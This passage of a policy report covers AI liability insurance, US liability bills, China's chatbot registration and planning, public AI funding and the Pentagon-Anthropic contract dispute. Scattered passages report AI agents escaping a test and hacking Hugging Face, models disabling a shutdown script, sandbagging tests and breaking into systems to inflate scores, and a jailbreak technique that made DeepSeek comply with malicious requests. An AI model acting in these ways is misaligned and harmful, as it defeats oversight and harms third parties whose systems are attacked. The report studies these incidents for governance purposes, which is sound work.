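Trout doesn't expect the market to produce this kind of insurance without a law. Trout recommends requiring a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through a single mutual insurer, which its clients own together. A single insurer would not have to underprice risks to win clients, as competing insurers have sometimes done. Developers could not use a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. Trout thinks a requirement that also covered routine accidents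 would be worse.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research. One weakness of the proposal is that the developers would own the insurer that set their safety standards, which brings back some of the problems of self-regulation. Another is that the insurer would have to recognize when safety work reduces risk. If it can't tell that a precaution has halved the risk, the premium stays at $1 billion and the developer gains nothing from the precaution. Audits could supply some of the evidence, but nobody has accident statistics for AI like those that car insurers rely on.

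### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would cover only part of the possible damage from a nuclear accident and companies were reluctant to build reactors without a limit on their liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gave them that limit. Under the current rules, a plant's owner buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Above that, the industry's liability ends and Congress decides what to do. In a very serious accident, the owners give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

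Nuclear companies watch each other's plants partly because they share this bill, and the Accord creates no such shared bill for AI companies. There are more than 90 American reactors but only a handful of frontier developers, so an AI version would require much larger contributions. Five developers would each have to contribute $3.2 billion to raise the same $16 billion.

The Act is a poor guide to pricing risk. The government originally backed the private insurance with its own guarantee, but Trout notes that it charged essentially flat rates for the guarantee and later phased it out. The contributions after an accident are flat too, so the owner of a safe reactor owes as much as the owner of a dangerous one. The liability limit may also be far too low. Japan's government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, including work on the plant itself, at well over $100 billion.

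Speakers on the panel that Keith covered discussed an AI insurance requirement based on Price-Anderson. If Congress also copied the nuclear limit on liability, $16 billion, developers could have less reason to take precautions than they do without insurance. The precaution in the example would be worth $0.08 billion to the developer under that cap, compared with $0.1 billion with no insurance.

### The insurance on sale

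Developers have bought very little cover compared with the $100 billion in the example. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though another of the paper's sources said the figure was much lower.

Most AI insurance is for companies that sell or use AI products. Munich Re has sold policies for years that pay when an AI system performs worse than promised. The startup Armilla offers related cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, and Trout's employer insures AI agents that pass an audit. These policies help businesses adopt AI, but they mostly cover product failures, where Trout expects insurance to do the least.

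Other insurers want to cover less AI risk. Since January 2026, they have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability cover by adding standard clauses from Verisk, which drafts template policies for the American industry. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that this wastes an opportunity, because companies that want lower premiums adopt better safety practices, which then become standard. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to approve or reject insurers' requests for exclusions quickly, which would at least let a hospital know whether its policy covers harm caused by a rogue AI agent. They also ask governments to require frontier companies to have explicit AI cover when they sell to the state.

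### Making near misses expensive

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes another way to make companies pay for risking disasters they could never afford. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a small accident could easily have been a catastrophe. The amount would reflect the risk the company imposed on everyone else.

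Without the precaution, the developer in the example exposes society to an expected loss of $10 billion a year. Suppose it also has a 10% yearly chance of a minor accident of the same kind, costing $10 million, and the precaution would halve that chance too. To charge the developer $10 billion a year on average, courts would have to award $100 billion after each minor accident. The developer could pay only $20 billion, but even an award of that size would make the precaution worth about $1 billion a year to it, ten times as much as before. Weil would add compulsory insurance to make larger awards collectable.

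Existing law is an obstacle to using punitive damages this way. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the victim's actual loss. In the example, that limit would be $90 million, which would add only $4.5 million a year to the $100 million that the precaution is already worth to the developer. The Court has let juries consider harm that might have happened, but it has barred them from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case. Some states, including California and New York, don't let companies insure against punitive damages.

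Weil's proposal also faces practical objections. A jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and the disaster might come without a smaller accident first. Companies would have more reason to hide near misses. Some of the organisations that AI models broke into in 2026 never noticed the intrusion, and a developer that expected ruinous damages might not tell them. The proposal therefore needs to be paired with strict reporting rules.

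### The bills in Congress

Senators and representatives have proposed several ways to make AI companies easier to sue. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would be liable, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (September 2025) | Senators Durbin and Hawley | Developers, for defective design, failure to warn and other product faults; businesses that use AI, for misuse or unauthorised changes |
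| Trump America AI Act (draft, March 2026) | Senator Blackburn | Developers, for negligence, product defects and broken warranties; businesses that substantially modify or intentionally misuse a product |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (October 2026) | Senators Hawley and Murphy | Developers and operators, for hacking by their agents |
| CLAIM Act (draft, October 2026) | Representative Trahan | Developers, for harm that their agents cause to other people |

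The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let individuals and state attorneys general sue in federal court, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The harms it covers include emotional distress, which fits its sponsors' concern about children and chatbots. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that companies would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping their tools" instead of keeping America ahead. To address contracts that shift costs to customers, Blackburn's draft would void terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

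The two October proposals respond to the year's break-ins. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act as making it easier for third parties to sue developers. Third parties need the help most because they have no contract with the developer and aren't customers who could switch to a competitor.

Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, a developer that knew, or had reason to know, that its agents could hack would be liable if it didn't put reasonable safeguards in place. People who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage would be liable too, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Current federal hacking law mostly covers intentional break-ins, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. But OpenAI knew that its agents could hack, so under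 the bill a court would ask whether its safeguards were reasonable.

The bill also carries criminal penalties, and Murphy says the heads of big AI companies could "face prison time". That would partly avoid the insolvency problem, since an executive can't pass a prison sentence on to an insurer or escape it through bankruptcy. But prosecutors would have to connect a particular person to the failure, and the speakers in Keith's report warned against assuming criminal intent just because an agent broke the law.

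As alternatives to lawsuits, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes giving companies immunity in return for audits and disclosure, or paying victims from a fund regardless of who was at fault. Immunity would encourage openness, but a company would have less reason to worry about dangers its auditor had missed. A fund would pay victims quickly, but it would make companies more careful only if the riskier ones had to contribute more. It could also compensate victims of a disaster that would bankrupt the developer, as long as it already held enough money.

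## How China plans and registers its AI industry

China's government prefers to step in before a product hurts somebody, while liability law applies only afterward. The government tells ministries, provinces and companies what AI should do for the economy, and it requires companies to register public chatbots before launch.

### How an instruction travels

Instructions usually start with the Communist Party. In July 2024 its Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, and in April 2025 Xi set out the Party's wider aims for AI to the Political Bureau. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns such guidance into policies that officials can act on. Its main AI policy is "AI Plus", which means adding AI to existing activities such as farming or teaching. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), a set of "opinions"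 published on 26 August, gives these targets.

| Year | Target |
|---|---|
| 2027 | AI works its way deeply into six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. More than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents |
| 2030 | More than 90% adoption. The "intelligent economy" is a major source of growth |
| 2035 | China has fully entered an intelligent economy and society |

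The adoption percentages are less precise than they look. China's digital plan for 2026 to 2030 puts adoption at 40% in 2025 but doesn't explain how to calculate it, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*. It would be odd to count a phone with a built-in assistant and an agent that runs a warehouse in the same total, and an official under pressure to reach 70% would have a reason to count phones.

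All the numerical targets are also for adoption. The opinions call for risk warnings, emergency response and better security assessments, but they set no targets for how many models to test or how quickly to report accidents to the authorities.

The opinions are addressed to ministries and provincial governments, and contain no penalties for companies. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, coordinates the work, and each region adapts it to local conditions. Suppose a company sells software that helps doctors read scans. Under the opinions, officials should promote AI-assisted diagnosis in an orderly way. The National Health Commission writes guidelines for hospitals, technical committees write standards, and a city picks hospitals for a trial. For the company, the result is mostly a chance to sell its software, subject to conditions.

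Officials have acted at each of these stages. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) reports that the education and commerce ministries and the health commission have written guidelines for their own sectors. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reports that China had nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026. Local governments add their own measures, such as Shenzhen's regulations, and state investment funds supply some of the money.

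*What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (Rai, 2026) describes a newer instruction, in which the State Council's general office asks for employment-risk assessments of some AI projects and for caution in industries that employ many people. The office also encourages companies to warn workers early and help them retrain. So a provincial official now has a numerical target for spreading AI quickly and an instruction, with no number attached, to watch how quickly it spreads. Planning lets the government consider a harm that companies would otherwise leave others to deal with, but the official still has to choose between the target and the instruction.

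### Getting a chatbot registered

A company in China that has trained its own model and wants to offer a chatbot to the public must follow the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. These require a security assessment and registration for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a category that in practice includes most public chatbots.

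The company tests its model and sends the results to the Shanghai office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The local office checks the documents, tries out the model and passes the application to the national CAC. If the regulator is satisfied, the company gets a registration number and can launch. The process is officially a filing, but for the company it works like a licence because it can't launch without one.

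Registration is easier for a company that builds an app on someone else's registered model, because it only has to register with the local office. Either way, the company must show users which registered model it uses and the model's number.

The tests come from TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies use it to prepare their applications. The 2024 document set these pass marks.

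| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

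Under the requirement in the last row, a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse anything sensitive. The questions the chatbot should answer include ones about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so it has to discuss politics in an acceptable way.

The document lists 31 risks. Eight are breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, promoting terrorism or spreading obscenity. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as stealing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in services that need high security, such as medical advice.

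These pass marks suit harms that are individually small. A chatbot can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, which is tolerable if those answers are rude or wrong about history. It can also pass while answering 5% of the questions it should refuse. If those failures are random, someone who asks 20 different forbidden questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. That risk would be far too high if the questions were about how to make a biological weapon.

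Once the chatbot is running, the company must label its output. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, sound and video have needed a label that people can notice, and files also need a hidden one in their metadata. Social media platforms have to look for the hidden label and warn their users. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the company must record who received it and keep the record for at least six months. These rules make fraud easier to trace when the criminal uses a registered service, though people who run their own copy of an open model can leave the labels off.

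Officials can inspect the service later and require the company to explain its training data and algorithms. They also run campaigns against whole categories of abuse. The CAC said that in the first phase of a 2025 campaign, it dealt with more than 3,500 AI apps, agents and other products that broke the rules. This is a sign that enforcement is serious, but also that many products reached the public without meeting the requirements.

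### How many services have registered

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. By 30 June 2026 it had registered 988, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). By 31 October 2026 it had registered 1,245, and local offices had registered another 955 apps built on them, according to the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

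| | New services, national | New apps, local | Total services | Total apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

National registrations rose slowly over these six months, while local ones more than tripled. Most of the growth is therefore in products that use a model the regulator has already examined. This saves time, but a flaw that the first examination missed can spread to every app built on the model.

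The notices omit how many applications the regulator refused, how many companies gave up, and how long applicants waited, so readers can't use them to judge how strict or slow the approval process is.

### New rules in 2026

An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January. Its one article on AI commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to strengthening ethics rules, risk monitoring and supervision. It gives AI developers no detailed new duties. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious security failures to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million), which a large company could easily afford. The government can hurt such a company much more by suspending its service.

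In April ten government departments issued a trial guideline on reviewing the ethics of AI work. According to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), reviewers should consider human well-being, fairness, whether people can control the system, the choice of training data and the design of the model. Under China's general research-ethics rules of 2023, an organisation's own committee does most reviews, and outside experts re-examine a short list of riskier projects. Ethics review is therefore close to supervised self-regulation. Its main advantage is that it can begin during research, before there is a product to register. This could help prevent dangerous experiments if committees were willing to stop their own colleagues.

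Rules on human-like AI services, such as virtual companions, followed on 15 July. The December 2025 draft required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours, bring in a human when a user talked about suicide, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) shows that the rules immediately affected products. Only one of the 133 services that the CAC registered in September and October offered human-like interaction.

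China has also started to regulate agents separately. In May the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Under their policy, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final decision. Officials have begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI says it would be the first in the world.

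### The law that hasn't arrived

The State Council planned to send a draft AI law to the legislature in 2023 and again in 2024, then left it out of its 2025 plan. In March 2026 the justice minister promised only faster research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). On 3 November an NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, said the government would speed up a basic, comprehensive law, while Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no national statute on AI. Three days later the legislature's standing committee ended a session in which it passed laws on subjects including corruption and Antarctica, but none on AI, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

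The delay is partly deliberate. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation*, a newsletter from a Chinese firm, defends writing narrow rules for specific problems first and a general law later, once officials have learned from them. It also suggests eventually moving the rules on registration and security assessment into a higher-level law, which would make them easier to enforce.

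Scholars have written several drafts of an AI law in the meantime, including one from Zhejiang University in October 2026. The 2024 *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* shows what such a law might contain. Provincial governments would have to include AI in their economic plans. Developers could train on copyrighted work without permission or payment if they named the source and didn't unreasonably harm the owner. People could demand an explanation of an automated decision that seriously affected them and request a new decision with human involvement. If the operator of an important computing centre could no longer run it, officials could hand it to another company.

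### The government's case

Chinese officials say they give development and security equal weight. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said so in September, when American researchers' warnings about extinction were in the news. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that he promised to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" and to prevent it from getting out of control. In July the NDRC compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*.

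The slogan has a better argument behind it than its wording suggests. A country that falls behind in AI may come to depend on rivals who can cut it off, as the United States has done with advanced chips, so from Beijing's point of view slow development is itself a security problem. Companies can also accept strict rules more easily if they have time and room to make mistakes. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* reports that Wang promised transition periods, supervised trials in particular industries, and regular reviews to remove rules that no longer fit. He also said developers would have to be open about security risks, accidents and vulnerabilities.

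The most detailed version of this policy is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which TC260, a national standards committee, writes under the CAC's guidance. The third edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), appeared on 14 September. It calls innovation the "first priority" and preventing risk the starting point and goal of governance. These aims can conflict, for example when a developer finds a serious fault in a model a week before a rival's launch, and the principles give no rule for choosing between them. The framework is also guidance, so it doesn't bind companies the way registration rules do.

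### Which dangers the rules reach

China's rules deal best with harm from what chatbots tell people. They cover political speech, obscenity, discrimination, privacy and fake images, and the rules on virtual companions also cover emotional dependence. A parent worried about a child's virtual companion has more detailed protections in China than in most other countries, though Western critics sometimes dismiss the rules as censorship.

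The rules do much less about severe risks from frontier models, because registration depends on whether a service can influence the public. The Interim Measures exempt models that aren't offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can train a very dangerous model and use it internally, or sell access only abroad, without registering it. If agents in a Chinese laboratory had broken out of a test and attacked another company, as OpenAI's did, the laboratory would not have needed to register them first. Laws against hacking would still apply, but only after the attack.

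TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) proposed registering AI systems by capability, once their computing and reasoning power passed a threshold. But the CAC's notice of November 2026 still bases registration on a service's influence on public opinion.

TC260-003 told developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malicious software or biological and chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for any of these risks, though it did require a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords.

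China's policymakers understand the dangers. The third edition of the framework describes models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, deliberately did badly on tests, and broke into outsiders' systems to improve their scores. The last example sounds very much like the attack on Hugging Face, though the framework doesn't name it. The framework also warns that AI may be starting to improve itself faster than people can foresee or control, which is close to Amodei's reason for wanting a slowdown. Outlook India reports that Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called in early September for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems.

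The planned agent standard could turn some of this into a binding duty. Its effect will depend largely on whether it covers agents that companies are still testing. It would also have to address open weights, which most leading Chinese developers publish. The framework states that people can remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy. Yet the AI Plus opinions direct officials to promote open-source AI, because it spreads the technology quickly and wins users abroad.

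In September 2025, CAISI, the American testing institute, gave some evidence that an open model's safeguards can be weak. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting past safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. CAISI works for a rival government, and the models are now old. CAISI also ran downloaded copies without the filters that a registered Chinese chatbot would have, although a criminal would use a downloaded copy too.

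### Censorship and safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety from accidents and security from enemies, and government documents apply it to almost any threat to public order. The first framework listed dangers to citizens' lives and property and to "ideological security". According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, the third still includes content that threatens the state's ideology, alongside the catastrophic risks that worry American lawmakers. It also treats foreign export controls as a safety risk built into AI itself.

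When one review covers both safety and political content, a company will spend its limited time before launch on the questions most likely to get its application rejected, which are often political. Outsiders also can't tell whether a model failed the review because it was dangerous or because it said something true about a forbidden subject. An independent researcher who finds a serious flaw might reasonably worry about publishing it.

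On the other hand, China's government already has a system for testing models, inspecting companies and taking products offline, and the United States has nothing comparable. China could add questions about pathogens to the required tests without waiting for a new law. Finding testers would be harder, because recognising a missing step in a recipe for a virus takes a biologist rather than an editor who can recognise banned opinions.

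### What Chinese companies have promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed AI safety commitments organised by the country's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open, and research the risks of advanced AI. The commitments resemble those American companies made to the Biden White House. The Chinese commitments are weaker than a good safety framework because they don't specify a capability that would make a company pause.

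Zhipu, a Beijing developer, also signed the 2024 Seoul summit commitments, which included publishing such thresholds. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies in 2025, none of them Chinese. The closest Chinese equivalent at the time was a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets warning levels and "red lines" for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control.

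Chinese companies may do more safety work than they publish, and they have less reason to advertise their caution when the government sets the rules. But work that outsiders can't see is hard to credit, and DeepSeek's failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's July index partly reflects how little it publishes. China has not proposed putting independent evaluators inside companies, so the public will probably keep depending on the state to learn what the companies do.

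### Does registration slow companies down?

Registration delayed the first chatbots. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 but couldn't open it to the general public until 31 August, five and a half months later. Part of that wait was for the rules, which took effect only on 15 August. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that a company in Hangzhou had failed its first review without getting a clear reason. The company asked others what to change and passed on its second try. The process took months, much longer than the 30-day voluntary review in the United States.

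AI-related industries still grew by more than 30% in the first half of 2026, and people around the world have downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times, officials say in Tang (2026), *AI-related industries maintain over 30% growth in H1*. China Daily reports an official count of more than 700 million generative AI users in June, 98 million more than six months earlier.

The download figure is the least useful of these, because a company can publish a model's weights without registering a public chatbot. The number of users is better evidence because it measures the market that registration controls. It shows that registration hasn't stifled that market, though nobody knows how large it would be without the rules. The evidence fits the view that registration can delay a consumer product by months but probably does little to slow frontier research, which is mostly exempt. The exemption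 also means that the dangers of that research go unexamined.

### Does it give companies certainty?

A Chinese company can read the pass marks, copy the procedure its competitors used and look up which services have passed. American developers had much less guidance in 2026, when Anthropic lost and regained permission to sell Fable 5 without seeing a public standard. Shen Juncheng, an employee of the Chinese developer MiniMax, praised the policy environment in the state newspaper China Daily. He may be sincere, but a company would not complain about its regulator there.

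Other parts of the system are hard to predict. The company writes its own test questions, but it doesn't know which ones the officials will ask. Officials also have a lot of discretion in interpreting phrases such as "social mobilisation capacity". The rules for registering ordinary algorithms give officials 30 working days to decide once they have the complete documents, but the Interim Measures set no deadline for a generative AI service. The rules also change often. A Chinese official told reporters in September 2026 that the authorities had written about 20 AI regulations since June 2025, more than one a month.

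Large companies with experienced government-relations staff can manage this uncertainty, and startups can avoid much of it by building on a registered model. Mid-sized companies that have trained their own model and are applying for the first time face the most uncertainty. Without relaxing any safety tests, the promised AI law could help them by setting a deadline for decisions and requiring officials to explain refusals.

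## Public funding, computing power and purchasing

China backs its plans for AI with state money, and other governments also pay for the kinds of AI they want. They can fund research, provide computing power, invest in companies, or buy products on condition that the seller follows certain rules. Because companies can turn down these offers, such tools are easier to introduce than a licensing requirement, but they are also limited in what they can achieve.

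### Safety research

A company that pays for safety research gets only part of the benefit, because a better way to detect deception in a model also helps its rivals. So companies are likely to do too little safety research, and public money can make up some of the difference.

Grants might also change how fast companies race. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms raced until the yearly risk of disaster reached 3%. If grants sped up safety research from half to three quarters of top speed, the firms would prefer to slow down together when that risk reached 1.5%.

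Britain's AI Security Institute runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project, which started with £15 million in July 2025. By February 2026 the programme had £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects. Some of the money is private, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, whose models the institute also tests. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* put private investment in generative AI at $33.9 billion in 2024, about 900 times the programme's budget. The comparison is rough, since much of that investment pays for ordinary business software, and developers also do their own safety research. It is too early to say whether any of the 60 projects has made a model safer.

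With so little money, a government should probably fund work that companies have reason to avoid. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for research that would make their two highest levels of audit possible. A developer has little commercial reason to fund such research, because the resulting methods could reveal that it had lied.

### Public computers

University researchers need a lot of computing power to study large models. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computers, data and models. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion on such a resource over six years. The pilot instead relied on contributions from agencies and companies, including $30 million in support from Nvidia and $20 million in computing credits from Microsoft.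 It has supported hundreds of projects. In 2025 the foundation offered up to $35 million over five years for a centre to run a permanent version, though that sum doesn't cover the computers.

Europe has spent more on hardware. JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, opened in September 2025. The EU and German governments shared its cost of about €500 million. It has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, which AI researchers share with climate scientists and physicists. xAI already had about 200,000 chips at its Memphis site early in 2025.

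Public computers support healthy AI development by letting people outside the leading companies build and test AI systems. They are much less useful for making frontier developers safer. A government could require anyone using its computers to publish their safety tests, but the companies with the most dangerous models have bigger computers of their own and would not need to apply for access.

### Do China's guidance funds choose well?

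A Chinese government guidance fund pools money from the state, banks, state companies and private investors, and buys shares in businesses. Professional managers choose the businesses, but the government chooses the industry and often the place. A city that puts in 100 million yuan might require the managers to invest 150 million yuan in local companies.

*Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) counted 1,741 of these funds as of early 2020. The funds aimed to raise a total of 11 trillion yuan but had raised less than half of that. China set up a national fund for AI in January 2025, with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion).

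*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) finds that government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023. These firms looked weaker beforehand than the ones private funds chose, but they then grew faster. Government funds also spread their money more widely across the country, and private investors often invested in the same firms afterwards. So government funds seem to find promising companies that private investors overlook, particularly away from the big cities. But a firm can grow quickly because local officials buy its products, and the study can't show how the same firms would have done without the money.

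*Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) looked at direct subsidies to Chinese listed companies from 2007 to 2018. The money tended to go to less productive companies, and recipients later employed more people but did not become more productive. Guidance funds invest in companies rather than giving them money, so the result may not apply fully to them.

*Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2024) asked Chinese investment firms to rate made-up profiles of possible investors, and matched the firms with real investors who fit their preferences. The average firm disliked investors with government ties, mainly because it expected political interference. The best-performing firms disliked them most. A guidance fund may therefore have trouble attracting the managers who are best at choosing companies.

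Taken together, the evidence suggests that guidance funds can help new firms grow, but not that they reliably pick productive ones.

### Empty data centres and price wars

Local officials who read the same national plan tend to invest in the same things. In July 2025, Xi Jinping asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

Data centres are the clearest example of the waste. MIT Technology Review's *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom* (Chen, 2025) reports that Chinese companies and local governments announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, and had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024. It cites Chinese media reports that up to 80% of the new computing power was unused. The monthly rent for a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips fell from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000. Reuters' *China plans network to sell surplus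 computing power* (2025) reports that 20% to 30% of capacity was in use, and that more than 100 projects were cancelled in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023.

Some of these centres were in remote places with cheap electricity, which suited training models but not running chatbots that have to answer quickly. Many inexperienced investors had also built centres in the hope of subsidies or quick profits.

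The figures are more than a year old, and China's growing number of generative AI users may have filled some of the empty capacity since then. Private investors in other countries also build too much, but mostly with their own money. Local officials who overbuild lose public money, and they may have moved to better jobs before the losses are noticed.

The central government has tried to fix this. In January 2025 the State Council told local governments not to set up funds to attract businesses to their area, and to judge a fund on its overall results instead of punishing each loss. It also began planning a national network to sell spare computing power.

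Prices have fallen sharply too. After DeepSeek released a very cheap model in May 2024, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97% and Baidu made two of its models free. Customers gained, and cheap AI spread faster. But a developer that sells below cost has less to spend on testing, and a startup can't sell below cost for as long as Alibaba can. Guidance funds probably didn't start this price war, since Alibaba and Baidu were spending their own money. State investors may, however, keep weak competitors going for longer.

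By the three tests, China's spending has done well at helping newcomers and providing cheap access, but badly at putting investment to good use. It has also made growth less orderly in one respect, because a national plan encouraged every province to build the same thing at once.

### Conditions in government contracts

A government that buys AI can write its demands into the contract. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and that December the White House budget office told agencies how to write these requirements into contracts. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to the federal government for $1. They must have expected to gain something else, such as later contracts or a reputation as a trusted supplier, and their interest in these gives the government influence over them.

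China also has rules for buyers. The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cover the use of AI in Chinese government offices. They urge lower levels of government to use the same systems as the levels above them, which could reduce duplicated spending, but they don't explain how the higher levels should choose those systems. One ministry's choice could therefore spread through hundreds of local offices without any published safety standard.

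Brundage and colleagues would make outside audits a condition of public contracts, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. A hospital system could then refuse any model that lacked a recent audit. This seems sensible, and it would create demand for good auditors before a law required audits. But buyers can use the same power to make a company remove its safety limits.

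### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military and intelligence agencies had been using its model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. The company had obtained a top-secret clearance with those limits in place, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

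That autumn, in negotiations over a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that existing law wasn't written with AI's surveillance abilities in mind. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

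| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he will designate it a supply chain risk, or may use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude |
| 26 February | Amodei refuses in public |
| 27 February | Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth tells military contractors to stop doing any business with the company |
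| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 4 March | Emil Michael, the official who wrote the risk memo, emails Amodei a new draft contract and writes that they are "very close here" |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |

Hegseth's two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it. He had already told Amodei that the Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers, and hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply AI to the military. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called that deal's safety provisions "safety theater". Whatever the merits of OpenAI's terms, a developer that insists on a limit can lose the business to a rival within a day, just as a careful firm usually loses a race to a faster one.

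Two courts then reached opposite results, partly because Hegseth had used two different laws.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, the cause was a contract dispute |
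| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, 25 September |

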